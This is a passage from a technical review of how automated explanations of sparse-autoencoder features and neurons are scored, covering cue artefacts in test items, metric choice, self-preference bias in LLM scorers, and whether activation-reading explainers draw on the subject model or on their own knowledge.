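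The formula also implies a remedy, which is to give each inactive passage the mark pattern of a randomly chosen activating passage. The two distributions are then the same, TV is 0, and every rule based on the marks has an expected score of 0.5. Chen derived this method but did not build a set of items with it. Detection avoids the problem because its passages have no marks.

### The right passage or the right token

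Simulation has a different weakness. When the test mixes strongly activating passages with random ones, a scorer can earn a fair correlation by recognising which passages are active, without knowing which tokens are. The pooled correlation splits exactly into two parts:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

The first part comes from differences between tokens within a passage and the second from differences between passages. In the formula, r_w is the correlation between true and predicted activations after subtracting each passage's average from its tokens' values, and r_b is the correlation between the passages' true and predicted averages, weighted by passage length. η² is the share of the variation in true activations that lies between passages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions.

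In the two passages "Banks swapped yen for dollars as prices rose" and "The river froze in early December last year", the currency feature has a value of 8 on *yen* and *dollars* and 0 on every other word. The squared deviations from the overall average add up to 112, of which 16 comes from the difference between the two passages' averages, so η² = 16/112 = 1/7 and η ≈ 0.38. Three explanations divide up as follows.

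| Explanation | Tokens the scorer predicts | Within passages | Between passages | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Names of currencies" | *yen*, *dollars* | 0.86 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| "Any text about finance" | All of the first sentence | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| "The yen and names of months" | *yen*, *December* | 0.43 | 0 | 0.43 |

The second and third explanations have similar scores for opposite reasons. The finance explanation identifies the right sentence but does not distinguish between the tokens within it. Its score equals η, the highest score possible for a prediction that is constant within each passage.

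On 400 of OpenAI's GPT-2 XL neurons, η averaged 0.288, while GPT-4's simulation score averaged 0.160. A predictor that knew only the average activation of each passage would therefore have scored higher than GPT-4. Chen then gave GPT-4's explanations to a second scorer, Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers. Jev scored 0.197, which is 0.037 higher than GPT-4. About 0.027 of that difference came from differences between passages and only 0.010 from differences within them.

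That comparison was between scorers, but one explainer could outscore another for the same reason. An explainer that describes the general topic of its examples will score well on differences between passages, and one that names the exact word will score well on differences within them. Reporting the two parts of the score separately shows which kind of description produced the lead.

### Whether the cues change a comparison

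To remove the position cue, Chen cut new 64-token passages from ordinary web text, with the most strongly activating token at a random position. Each of 49 features had about five activating passages and five random ones. On these *natural windows*, predicting the same position for every feature gave a correlation of at most 0.015. Jev reached 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with *shuffled explanations*, which belong to other features. Most of the 0.331 came from variation within passages.

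So a scorer's results can show that it uses the explanation when the items require it. Jev's results are hard to check, though, because its maker does not disclose its design or training data. Chen repeated the test with Llama 3.1 8B, an open model whose results are easier for others to check. It scored 0.194 with real explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones, but 0.194 was not clearly better than a benchmark of 0.171, which uses the true activations to choose the best position for each feature.

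Anyone who builds such passages needs to include the special token that marks the beginning of a text when computing the activations. Chen's values for Neuronpedia's own passages had a median correlation of 0.978 with the published ones when the token was included, but only 0.082 when it was left out.

Jev's average score was higher on Neuronpedia's stored passages, at 0.478, even though the explanations were the same. The two sets also differ in length and in the proportion of inactive passages, so the cue may not account for the whole 0.147 gap. Whatever the cause, two pipelines could give identical explanations scores that far apart.

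The cue could change the level of the scores without changing how they rank features. Before running the analysis, Chen wrote down a test for whether the cue reorders features. The test would show harm if Jev's scores on the stored passages correlated more strongly with the position rule's scores than with Jev's own scores on natural windows. The rank correlations were 0.512 with the position rule's scores and 0.732 with Jev's scores on natural windows, so the test did not show harm. It could have missed a moderate effect, because on artificial data it did not detect harm until the cue made up 60% of the mixture that determined the scores.

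A second test is closer to a comparison of explainers. Most of the 49 features had two explanations on Neuronpedia, and a few had more. For 36 features, the explanation that scored best on the stored passages also scored best on natural windows, compared with about half expected by chance. The mismatch on the other 13 may only be noise, since scores from two halves of the same set of passages differed about as often on which explanation was best.

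There is little direct evidence that language models exploit the cues. For the first 50 features, three scorers each had 16 items on which the ninth-token rule gave the wrong answer, and they mostly answered these items correctly. But their accuracy on a feature rose somewhat with the count rule's accuracy, which could mean that they used the count or that some features are easier by every measure. For now, a published ranking of explainers on such items may well be right. The case for distrusting it rests on one preprint, whose evidence about rankings comes almost entirely from one SAE.

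### Explanations that are too broad or too narrow

A metric can also score a bad explanation too highly even when the items contain no cues. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng test for this by corrupting correct labels, which record whether a concept is present in each input. Their *missing-labels test* randomly deletes half of the positive labels to imitate an explanation that is too narrow. Their *extra-labels test* randomly adds false positive labels until the number of positives doubles, to imitate an explanation that is too broad. A sound metric should give a lower score in both cases.

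The table gives the percentage of neurons for which the score fell by more than 0.001, averaged over several vision and language models. To pass, a metric had to exceed 90% on both tests, both in this table and on simulated neurons. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
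| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Correlation, half top-activating and half random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, all inputs sampled evenly | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |

The usual metrics for scoring explanations are balanced accuracy, AUC, and correlation on a mixture of top and random inputs. All three often miss explanations that are too broad, because most features are rarely active. Suppose a feature is active on 10 passages out of 10,000, and an explanation matches those 10 plus 10 others. Half of its matches are wrong, so its precision is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67. But it matches only 10 of the 9,990 inactive passages, so its balanced accuracy is 0.9995. A detection test with 50 random inactive passages would include none of the 10 false matches about 95% of the time, and the explanation would then get a perfect score.

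Passing is a minimum requirement, but a metric that fails can still be useful. Oikarinen and colleagues also checked how well each metric separates correct from incorrect explanations of neurons whose function is known, such as those in a classifier's last layer. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation on evenly sampled inputs averaged 0.88, F1 0.81 and balanced accuracy 0.80, so balanced accuracy, which failed, did almost as well as F1, which passed. Correlation on the mixture of top and random inputs averaged only 0.66. The drawback of even sampling is that a scorer must process a great deal of text to include a few activations of a rare feature.

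Some tests have the opposite bias. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), a language model reads the explanation and writes five texts that should activate the feature and five that should not. The explanation passes if the first five produce a higher average activation than the other five. For the currency feature, "dollars and euros" would pass because texts about dollars and euros activate it, and the test would not reveal that the explanation omits the yen. Such a test works best alongside a measure of recall on real text.

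### One explanation for many features

An explanation can be true of a feature and still fail to distinguish it from other features. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that experts had labelled by hand. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82% of them shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features, although the experts' notes show that some of these differ, with one active in algebra and another in scientific writing.

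If two features have the same explanation and are active on the same test passages, every detection score must be the same for both. If they are active on similar passages, their scores will be similar. An explainer can therefore score well by giving a whole family of features one description that fits them all. McCann treats this as separate from other problems in the field, such as the high scores of features from randomly initialised networks.

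The count is limited evidence about explainers because the labels came from people. McCann expects language models to repeat themselves more but did not test this. Many of the 101 features are also in different layers or models, where some repetition is natural. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) avoids this second problem by using five coffee-related features from a single SAE. For each feature, the study used ten words that should activate it according to its description, then measured how strongly every feature responded to each set. It concluded that the descriptions did a poor job of distinguishing the features.

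McCann proposes a *discrimination score* to measure this. For each feature, a researcher finds its neighbours, which are the other features active on the most similar sets of texts. For each neighbour, the researcher draws pairs of texts, one that activates only the original feature and one that activates only the neighbour. The score is the share of pairs in which the scorer, given the original feature's explanation, rates the first text as more likely to activate that feature. Suppose the currency feature has a neighbour that is active on prices written with a symbol. Given the explanation "names of currencies", the scorer should rate "The yen fell on Tuesday" above "Tickets cost $40". The explanation "words to do with money" fits both texts, so it would score about 0.5. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, the test takes 32 pairs per feature. McCann did not run it.

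McCann's alternative, which takes less compute, is to divide a detection score by the number of features with the same label. This would be a bad way to compare explainers, because an explainer could avoid the penalty by wording the same vague description differently each time.

A simpler option is to use *hard negatives*. For example, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses passages on which the feature is inactive but a similar feature is active. The table gives average AUCs for the same explanations on random and hard passages. The averages cover eight subject models and are calculated from the study's published results for 100 randomly chosen features in a standard SAE for each model.

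| Explainer and scorer | Random inactive passages | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen explains, Mistral scores | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Mistral explains, Qwen scores | 0.76 | 0.68 |

The pairing in which Qwen explains is ahead for all eight subject models with random passages, but neither pairing is consistently ahead with hard negatives. The original lead might have come from the scorer, and scores with hard negatives are closer to chance, which leaves less room for a gap. Still, a researcher who had used only random passages would have reported a consistent difference that a harder test did not reproduce.

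### Controls to run for every explainer

For *shuffled explanations*, each feature should get an explanation that the same explainer wrote for another feature, so that length and style stay the same. The useful figure is the difference between the real and shuffled scores. Suppose explainer A scores 0.76 with real explanations and 0.58 with shuffled ones, while B scores 0.74 and 0.51. A has the higher score, but the right explanation adds 0.18 for A and 0.23 for B. A's descriptions are general enough to fit other features, which may explain its small lead.

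Shuffling the explanations tests whether the scorer uses them, but a rule that ignores explanations is also needed to test whether the items require them. When Chen shuffled the explanations for Neuronpedia's stored passages, Jev kept only about 6% of its simulation score, so it was clearly using them. But its score of 0.478 was far below the 0.72 from always predicting activity on the middle token.

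The researcher should choose the *explanation-free rules* before seeing any scores, because anyone who tries enough rules will find one that does well by luck. Chen's list includes predicting activity at a fixed position, answering according to whether a certain position has a mark, and answering according to the number of marks. The researcher should report the best rule's score next to every explainer's score on the same items. If the explainers come from pipelines with different items, each pipeline needs its own baseline.

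Running the scorer with a *blank explanation* measures how well it can guess from the passage alone. The result is the same for every explainer, so one run per scorer and set of items is enough. This control can mislead when the scorer is a model trained for the task, because the model may do badly with a blank simply because its training included none. The fair control for a trained scorer is a second model trained without explanations. Chen trained a small scorer that scored 0.526 on new features from Neuronpedia. With a blank explanation it scored only 12% as much, because it had seen no blanks in training. An identical model trained without explanations scored 0.438, or 83% as much.

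The test should include *hard negatives* as well as the usual random passages. The similar features need to be chosen carefully, because two features may be so alike that no short description could separate them, and even an excellent explanation would then score well below 1. The scores are therefore more useful for ranking explainers than for measuring how good any one of them is. An explainer that leads only on random passages can identify the general subject, which may be all that someone searching a large set of features needs. The score on hard negatives matters more to someone choosing between five features about coffee.

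## Separating the explainer's quality from the scorer's preferences

Even when the test items are sound, a score depends on how the scorer interprets the explanation. Two scorers will rank explainers A and B differently if one makes better use of A's descriptions and the other of B's. The risk is greatest when the scorer is the same model as one of the explainers or comes from the same family, as when both are Llama models of different sizes.

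### How a scorer can favour one explainer

The simplest reason a scorer might favor explanations from its own model family is shared vocabulary. If explainer A describes a currency feature as "legal tender", a scorer from A's family may take the phrase to cover all names of currencies. Another scorer may take it to mean only banknotes and coins, and answer no when asked whether "The yen fell on Tuesday" fits the description.

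An explainer and a scorer can also share a mistake. For example, a feature might be active on the quetzal, the lempira and the balboa, which are Central American currencies, and the explainer might call them South American. A scorer that makes the same mistake will mark the right passages, so the false explanation will get a high score. If the scorer places the currencies correctly, it will not mark those passages, and the explanation will get a low score.

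Scorers also differ in how they handle long or hedged wording. On the ten currency passages from the first section, a scorer that ignores the hedge in "names of currencies, and sometimes other words to do with money" gives it 0.90, the same as plain "names of currencies". A scorer that applies the hedge also marks the mortgage and invoice passages as matches, which lowers the score to 0.70.

Training may lead a scorer to favour an explainer from a different model family. Activation-reading explainers often learn from labels written by a prompted model and pick up its phrasing. If that model later acts as the scorer, it reads text in its own style. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) cites work by Dawei Li and colleagues in which judges favoured models trained on text the judges had generated. A scorer trained on one explainer's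 labels could develop a similar preference.

### Rating an explanation and predicting with it

Some pipelines score an explanation by asking a language model to rate it. *ScopeSAE* (2026) gives GPT-4o the passages that most activate a feature and asks, in a single prompt, for a description and a score. The study checks GPT-4o's annotations against human ones, but the score is still a rating, so a plausible description can score well without predicting anything.

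Detection is a classification task in which the subject model's activations determine the right answers, which protects against a scorer simply liking one explainer's style. Suppose a scorer likes explainer A's style and therefore says yes to an extra tenth of both the active and the inactive passages. The share of active passages it gets right rises from 0.80 to 0.90, the share of inactive ones falls from 0.90 to 0.80, and balanced accuracy stays at 0.85. AUC doesn't change either if the scorer's confidence rises equally for every passage, because the order of the passages stays the same.

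Plain accuracy lacks this protection. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, tests each explanation on four activating passages and ten random ones. If a scorer's preference for A led it to label an extra tenth of each group as activating, it would gain 0.4 correct answers and lose 1, lowering A's accuracy by about 4 points.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, use Llama 3.1 70B as both an explainer and the scorer. They argue, but don't test, that classification reduces the resulting self-preference. The arithmetic above supports this for a scorer's general liking for its own explanations. But classification doesn't remove the effects of shared vocabulary, shared mistakes or tolerance of hedging, because these change which passages the scorer gets right.

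Pombal and colleagues ran the closest experimental test. They had twelve models judge their own and one another's outputs by giving yes-or-no verdicts on criteria that a program could check, such as whether a text avoids commas. For each judge, they measured how often it passed outputs that had failed a criterion. They then divided the judge's rate for its own outputs by its rate for outputs from models outside its family, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

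On an instruction-following test, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two clearly so. On a programming test, the ratio was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20.15 for GPT-5, but only 0.83 for the largest Qwen model. The high ratios may partly reflect repeated errors rather than a preference for the model's own output, since a model that misinterprets a problem when writing code may misinterpret it again when judging. However, Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5's ratio stayed high in most groups of outputs of similar difficulty.

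A yes-or-no format therefore doesn't prevent self-preference by itself. But these judges graded text their own model had written, whereas a detection scorer grades passages from elsewhere, so the ratios don't carry over to detection. The study also found much stronger self-preference when judges chose the better of two outputs, which makes it a particularly bad idea to ask one of the explainers which of two explanations is better.

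### Evidence from other kinds of text

A judge that prefers its own answers may have written better ones. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) controls for this by comparing a judge's scores with trusted reference judgments. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares the rank each medical answer gets from the model that wrote it with the rank the same answer gets from outside judges. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did, even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so anonymizing explanations is unlikely to solve the problem.

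Judge models also favor answers from other models in their own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four model families compare answers to 194 chat prompts. Every judge saw every pairing of families in both orders, but never its own answers. Support for each family's answers was 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points higher from the same-family judge than from the other three judges. Controlling for length, style and measured quality did not shrink the effect. Familiarity may explain much of it, because judges assigned roughly twice the probability per token to text from their own family. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%, although the researchers do not treat that as proof of cause.

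The direction of the bias varies between judges. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimates a positive self-bias for GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a negative one for Llama 3 8B, and no family bias for Llama or Mistral. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tests models that also process images and reports that Qwen-based models favoured one another in nine of twelve pairings. Yet in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Qwen judge was 2.78 points harsher on its own family than the other judges were. *UDA* (2025) reports differences from −38% to +90% across judges on one set of questions, a range that no standard correction could cover.

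None of these studies tested feature explanations, and there appears to be no published measurement of self-preference on them. The studies are a reason to check for self-preference, but they don't show how much it might affect a detection or fuzzing score.

### Crossing explainers with scorers

Researchers can check for scorer preferences by pairing every explainer with every scorer. Suppose models A and B explain the same features, and each then scores both sets of explanations on the same passages.

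| | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer A | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Explainer B | 0.74 | 0.73 |

Explainer A scores 0.04 higher than explainer B under scorer A, but 0.03 lower under scorer B. A study with only one of these scorers would have favored the explainer that shares the scorer's model. The contrast used to measure an own-model advantage also applies here, with scorers in place of subject models. An explainer gains an average of ½ × (0.04 + 0.03) = 0.035 when its own model does the scoring.

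That estimate needs both leads, because the 0.04 on its own could mean that A writes better explanations. Awuni and colleagues show that such a comparison can mislead. When they compared a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, Qwen looked strongly biased (0.160) and Yi, another open family, looked unbiased (−0.004). When they held the answers' family fixed and compared judges, both came out at 0.076. Qwen had looked more biased in the first comparison because its answers were stronger.

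Their correction can't be applied directly to detection. In their design, every judge distributes the same total support, so no judge is more generous overall, but detection scores have no fixed total. Explainer A scores 0.08 higher with scorer A than with scorer B, but explainer B also scores 0.01 higher with scorer A, so scorer A may just be the better scorer.

Averaging the two columns gives 0.74 for A and 0.735 for B, but this ranking would be fair only if both scorers gave their own explanations the same bonus. A scorer C from a third family gives A 0.72 and B 0.73. If C is neutral, B is the better explainer by 0.01, and A leads in the average only because scorer A adds 0.05 to its own explanations while scorer B adds 0.02 to its own.

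The easiest protection is a scorer from outside every explainer's family. For a trained explainer, the scorer should also come from outside the family of the model that wrote the training labels. Complete independence is hard to find because, as Pombal and colleagues point out, most models are probably related to some degree through similar training data or training on one another's outputs. Agreement between two outside scorers is better evidence than a result from only one.

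Panels of scorers help, but they still reflect their members' preferences. In Pombal and colleagues' study, a majority vote among judges from five families reduced self-preference without removing it. Awuni and colleagues found that changing a panel's make-up altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes relative to a panel balanced across families.

Using the same scorer for every explainer is not enough to separate the explainer's quality from the scorer's preferences if the scorer is also one of the explainers. Van der Ben and colleagues used Gemini Flash in both roles. A change of scorer can't account for differences between their explainers' scores, but Gemini Flash may have made better use of explanations in its own wording.

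### The Qwen–Mistral swap

With only two models available, a researcher can have each score the other's explanations. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan did this with Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small 24B to compare a standard SAE with their "bypass" SAE. In many subject models, a single direction accounts for most of the variation in activations, and a standard SAE uses dozens of features to reconstruct it. The bypass SAE is trained on activations with that direction removed.

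The table shows average AUCs against random inactive passages, first for the standard SAE, then for the bypass SAE. "Important" features are the 100 whose removal most worsened the subject model's predictions.

| Subject model | Important, Qwen explains | Important, Mistral explains | Random, Qwen explains | Random, Mistral explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.47 → 0.73 | 0.67 → 0.72 | 0.75 → 0.76 | 0.71 → 0.72 |
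| Pythia-160M | 0.57 → 0.74 | 0.63 → 0.71 | 0.72 → 0.74 | 0.70 → 0.70 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.55 → 0.73 | 0.67 → 0.74 | 0.77 → 0.76 | 0.73 → 0.76 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.57 → 0.76 | 0.65 → 0.74 | 0.81 → 0.80 | 0.79 → 0.77 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.52 → 0.72 | 0.59 → 0.70 | 0.79 → 0.82 | 0.76 → 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 → 0.74 | 0.83 → 0.73 | 0.82 → 0.81 | 0.78 → 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.80 → 0.76 | 0.79 → 0.75 | 0.83 → 0.81 | 0.79 → 0.76 |
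| Gemma 2 9B | 0.76 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.76 | 0.83 → 0.80 | 0.78 → 0.75 |

The swap works reasonably well for comparing SAEs. On the important features, the bypass moves the score in the same direction under both pairings for each of the eight subject models, but by different amounts. For GPT-2, the gain is 0.26 when Qwen explains (95% interval 0.20 to 0.31) and 0.05 when Mistral explains (0.01 to 0.09). With hard negatives, even the direction is uncertain. Averaged over the eight subject models, the score for important features rises from 0.57 to 0.62 when Qwen explains and falls from 0.64 to 0.62 when Mistral explains.

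The swap still can't rank the explainers, because the scorer changes along with the explainer. With the standard SAE, the pairing in which Qwen explains loses its lead on important features, where it trails for five of the eight subject models. If g stands for a model's skill as an explainer and s for its skill as a scorer, the lead of that pairing is

lead = (g_Qwen − g_Mistral) + (s_Mistral − s_Qwen)

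and the swap gives only the sum. Neither model scored its own text, so the swap gives no estimate of self-preference. Two further runs, with each model scoring itself, would complete the two-by-two table and show whether each model favours its own explanations. To rank the explainers, the most useful addition would be a third model scoring both sets.

### Wording, length and human checks

Having a third model paraphrase every explanation can remove differences in vocabulary. The paraphraser should come from a different model family than the explainers and scorers, and should see only the explanation, so that it cannot use the examples to improve the content. It may still misread "legal tender" or drop a useful detail, so the results should also include the original scores. If explainer A's lead with scorer A disappears after paraphrasing, wording probably caused it. A mistake shared by explainer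 and scorer, such as placing the quetzal in South America, will remain after any faithful paraphrase. Detection suits this test better than fuzzing, because van der Ben and colleagues found that fuzzing scores were unstable when only the wording changed.

Setting the same maximum length for every explainer is not enough to control for length. Delisle and Tan asked for one sentence and set a limit of 120 tokens, but one explainer could still average 12 words and another 60. The paraphraser can bring every explanation to about the same length, but this tests which explainer is more informative in, say, twenty words, and penalises an explainer whose longer descriptions contain real detail. Reporting scores at both natural and matched lengths shows how much of an explainer's lead depends on length.

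People can check a sample of explanations, preferably by doing the scorer's task, reading each explanation without knowing its source and marking which passages should activate the feature. The sample should include both random features and features on which the scorers disagree about the winner, with results reported separately because the disputed features are not typical. Human answers are noisy too. Two researchers who compared chat answers for Awuni and colleagues agreed on only 266 of 400 items, so a modest human sample could reveal a large scorer preference but would not reliably detect a difference of 0.01.

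Another option is to score explanations using the subject model's activations, as in the input test from *SAEExplainer*, instead of a language model's judgment. However, a language model still has to write the test texts from the explanation, and it can misread the explanation in the same ways as a scorer.

### Agreement among explainers

Kim and colleagues use agreement between explainers as a sign that an explanation is reliable. They tried DECODE, an interactive tool for finding faulty explanations, on all 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. Each feature has explanations from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and each explanation has three scores: detection, fuzzing and an *embedding score*. To compute the embedding score, which Paulo and colleagues introduced, an encoder network turns the explanation and the passages into vectors. The score is the AUC from ranking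 the passages by their similarity to the explanation, and it needs no language model as scorer.

To measure agreement, the software splits the explanations into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. If an explainer wrote p phrases, each has a weight of 1/p, so a long explanation counts no more than a short one. For a group with phrases from m of the N explainers:

group score = (m − 1)/(N − 1) × sum of the weights in the group

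consensus = sum of the group scores / N

Suppose the first explainer writes "names of currencies", the second writes "currencies" and "exchange-rate tables", and the third writes "numbers". The currency group has two explainers and a total weight of 1.5, so its score is ½ × 1.5 = 0.75. The other groups have one explainer each and score 0, so the consensus is 0.25. If all three had written "words to do with money", the consensus would be 1, even though that explanation is too broad.

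Agreement can therefore come from a shared bias, because language models learn from much of the same text, and explainers that see only a feature's strongest examples tend to miss the same weaker ones. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and use the three metrics as a second check. But Llama scores both detection and fuzzing, so only the embedding score is independent of the explainers.

The explainers also had different inputs. Llama was given 20 examples, five from each quarter of the feature's activation range, while the GPT and Gemini explanations came from Neuronpedia, which had used other settings. Disagreement may therefore reflect the examples rather than the models, and ranking the three by score would not compare them on the same evidence. Agreement despite different inputs is somewhat stronger evidence than agreement from identical inputs.

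Three interpretability researchers tested the tool. One found no pattern in a feature's examples and borrowed the phrase "careful examination of records" from the explainers' consensus, then found that several examples did not fit it. Another read the consensus before the examples and later reversed three labels. Kim and colleagues attribute the reversals to seeing the consensus first.

Automatic measures used without human judgement also missed many bad features. Kim and colleagues compared the tool's default thresholds with reference labels for 233 features, which one of them had assigned with help from Claude Opus 4.8. Of the features labelled as having no coherent pattern, the thresholds classified 58% as well explained.

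## Separating what the explainer knows from what the subject model encodes

Even an accurate scorer can give a high score to an explanation that draws little from the subject model, because it checks only whether the explanation is correct. Suppose the subject processes "The mint in Wellington struck a new coin", and an activation-reading explainer receives the resulting vector. Asked which currency is involved, the explainer answers "the New Zealand dollar". The subject may have connected Wellington with that currency, and the explainer may have read the connection from the vector. Or the vector may have preserved only the words of the sentence, and the explainer may have inferred the currency from its own knowledge of where Wellington is.

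Prompted explainers can make a similar mistake. An explainer shown "forty «euros»" and "ten «dollars»" will write "names of currencies" because it has learned that euros and dollars are currencies, even if the feature responds to any noun after a number.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, call information privileged if it is accessible from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. They tested explainers on activations from particular passages, not on SAE features. An SAE feature's direction isn't tied to one passage, so an explainer can't recover a single source text from it, but the explainer can still fill gaps with its own knowledge.

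### What the text alone can answer

The study covers two methods, Patchscopes and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT). Patchscopes inserts the activation of the passage's last token into a prompt and needs no training if the explainer and subject are the same model. LIT inserts the activations of all the tokens at one layer and trains its explainer on questions and answers about activations. In the main tests, the subject and explainer were either both Llama 3.1 8B or both Ministral 8B.

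Earlier studies tested these methods on six kinds of factual question, such as which currency a country uses or which company developed a product. Li and colleagues added a baseline in which the same model, without LIT's training, reads the passage and the question but gets no activations. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

| Method | Llama | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
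| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

If these questions required privileged information, the explainers with activations should have beaten the baseline. LIT beat it on two of Llama's six tasks, athletes' positions (0.66 against 0.59) and sports (0.84 against 0.76), but lost on food origins (0.45 against 0.58). Its wins may come from the scoring rule, which counted an answer as correct if it appeared in the first 20 tokens. LIT is trained to answer briefly, while an ordinary chat model may take longer to give the answer.

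A high score on these questions is not evidence of privileged information, because a model can get the same score from the text alone. However, the tie doesn't prove that LIT ignored the activations.

### Recovering the text from the activation

The baseline doesn't show whether an explainer that receives only a vector, and no text, could have taken this route. Li and colleagues therefore trained separate models on 8.8 million passages from a search dataset to reconstruct a passage from its activations at layer 15. An ordinary Llama then answered the questions from the reconstructed text.

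The reconstruction from the activations of all tokens was nearly perfect, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences. Answers based on the reconstructed text were right 64% of the time on average, compared with 61% for LIT at the same layer. The reconstructed text did better than LIT on three tasks, the same on one, and worse on the two about athletes.

A single activation preserves much less. The best reconstruction model scored only 13 on BLEU, and it changed "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" to "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". Answers based on the reconstructed text were still right about 30% of the time, compared with about 10% for Patchscopes when restricted to layer 15 and one attempt. Patchscopes scores higher in the table above because that test tried every layer of the explainer and counted a question as correct if any attempt succeeded.

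These results show that an explainer could answer by recovering the text, but they don't show that LIT or Patchscopes does so. A test of where the answers come from needs questions that can't be answered from the text.

### When the two models know different facts

PersonaQA, a dataset created for this purpose, describes 72 fictional people, each with a country and five favourites, such as a food and a sport. The subject models were trained on biographies of these people and interviews with them, but the explainers were not. At test time the subject was given only "My name is" and a name, and the explainer had to complete a phrase such as "The country of origin for".

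The facts came in three versions. In the original version, they suit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. The shuffled version reassigns them, so he comes from France and likes skiing. In the fantasy version, both names and facts are invented, as with Gravos Brixuna, who comes from Veloria and likes zephyrball. The table gives the share of countries each method got right with Llama.

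| Facts the subject learned | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Fantasy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LIT's 0.72 is weak evidence that it reads facts from the subject model, because it apparently infers countries from names. With a subject trained on shuffled facts, only 3% of LIT's answers matched what that subject had learned, while 94% matched the original facts.

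Patchscopes did better on shuffled sports (0.24) and board games (0.27), but it had 32 attempts at each question. A text-only model given 32 attempts scored 0.19 on both, so most of Patchscopes' score can be reached without the activation.

The zeros on the fantasy facts are harder to interpret. The subject model had learned many of these facts, with accuracies from 0.50 to 0.92 when prompted directly. But a model can store a fact without activating it whenever it reads a name, so the vector from "My name is Gravos Brixuna" may not have contained Veloria. The scoring also required the exact invented word, so "a ball game" would have been marked wrong for zephyrball. The shuffled version avoids the scoring problem because its answers are ordinary words, but LIT still failed there.

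The team next taught an explainer about the fantasy world, using a larger set of 200 people and at most ten possible answers per question. The averages below cover all six kinds of fact and are calculated from the published results. The top row uses the original 72 people.

| What the subject knew | What the explainer knew | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| These people | Nothing about the fantasy world | 0.00 | 0.00 |
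| These people | Other people from the same world | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Nothing about the fantasy world | These people | 0.27 | 0.37 |

The bottom row is the strongest evidence in the study. The subject had never learned the facts, so an explainer that only reported the subject's knowledge would have scored zero. Instead, the explainer supplied its own facts and scored about as well as in the middle row, where the subject knew the answers.

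The middle row may partly reflect information read from the activations, since guessing evenly among ten answers would be right only 10% of the time. A simple classifier trained on the subject's activations averaged 0.25, about the same as LIT. This suggests the activations contained some information about these people, but little that a simple method could extract.

*Activation Oracles* (2025) reports a more favourable result. Its explainers, trained to answer questions about activations in general, extracted facts from models fine-tuned on fictional people, using the same "My name is" prompt. The paper also notes that the fine-tuned models' knowledge seemed brittle, so some of the earlier failures may have been due to the subject models. PersonaQA results therefore depend on how the subject learned the facts and how the explainer was trained, and they don't show that such explainers in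 general cannot convey privileged information.

### When the question suggests the answer

Some answers come from the question's wording. Li and colleagues gave LIT activations from a passage about a New Zealand coin and told it that the currency "must be" the shekel. LIT agreed. When the prompt suggested the forint but expressed doubt, LIT corrected it to the New Zealand dollar. Even harmless rewording lowered LIT's accuracy by 0.044 on average.

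*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) defines a model that converts an activation into text without access to the question that someone will later ask, so the model can't follow hints in that question. For feature explanations, the equivalent precaution is a fixed prompt that gives no examples of likely answers.

### An explainer from another family

Li and colleagues also had Ministral explain Llama's activations. The table compares Ministral's accuracy after LIT training with Llama's accuracy when explaining its own activations, and with Ministral's accuracy when it read the text.

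| Question | Llama explains Llama | Ministral explains Llama | Ministral, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| Food's country | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Product's company | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.68 |
| Star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.67 |

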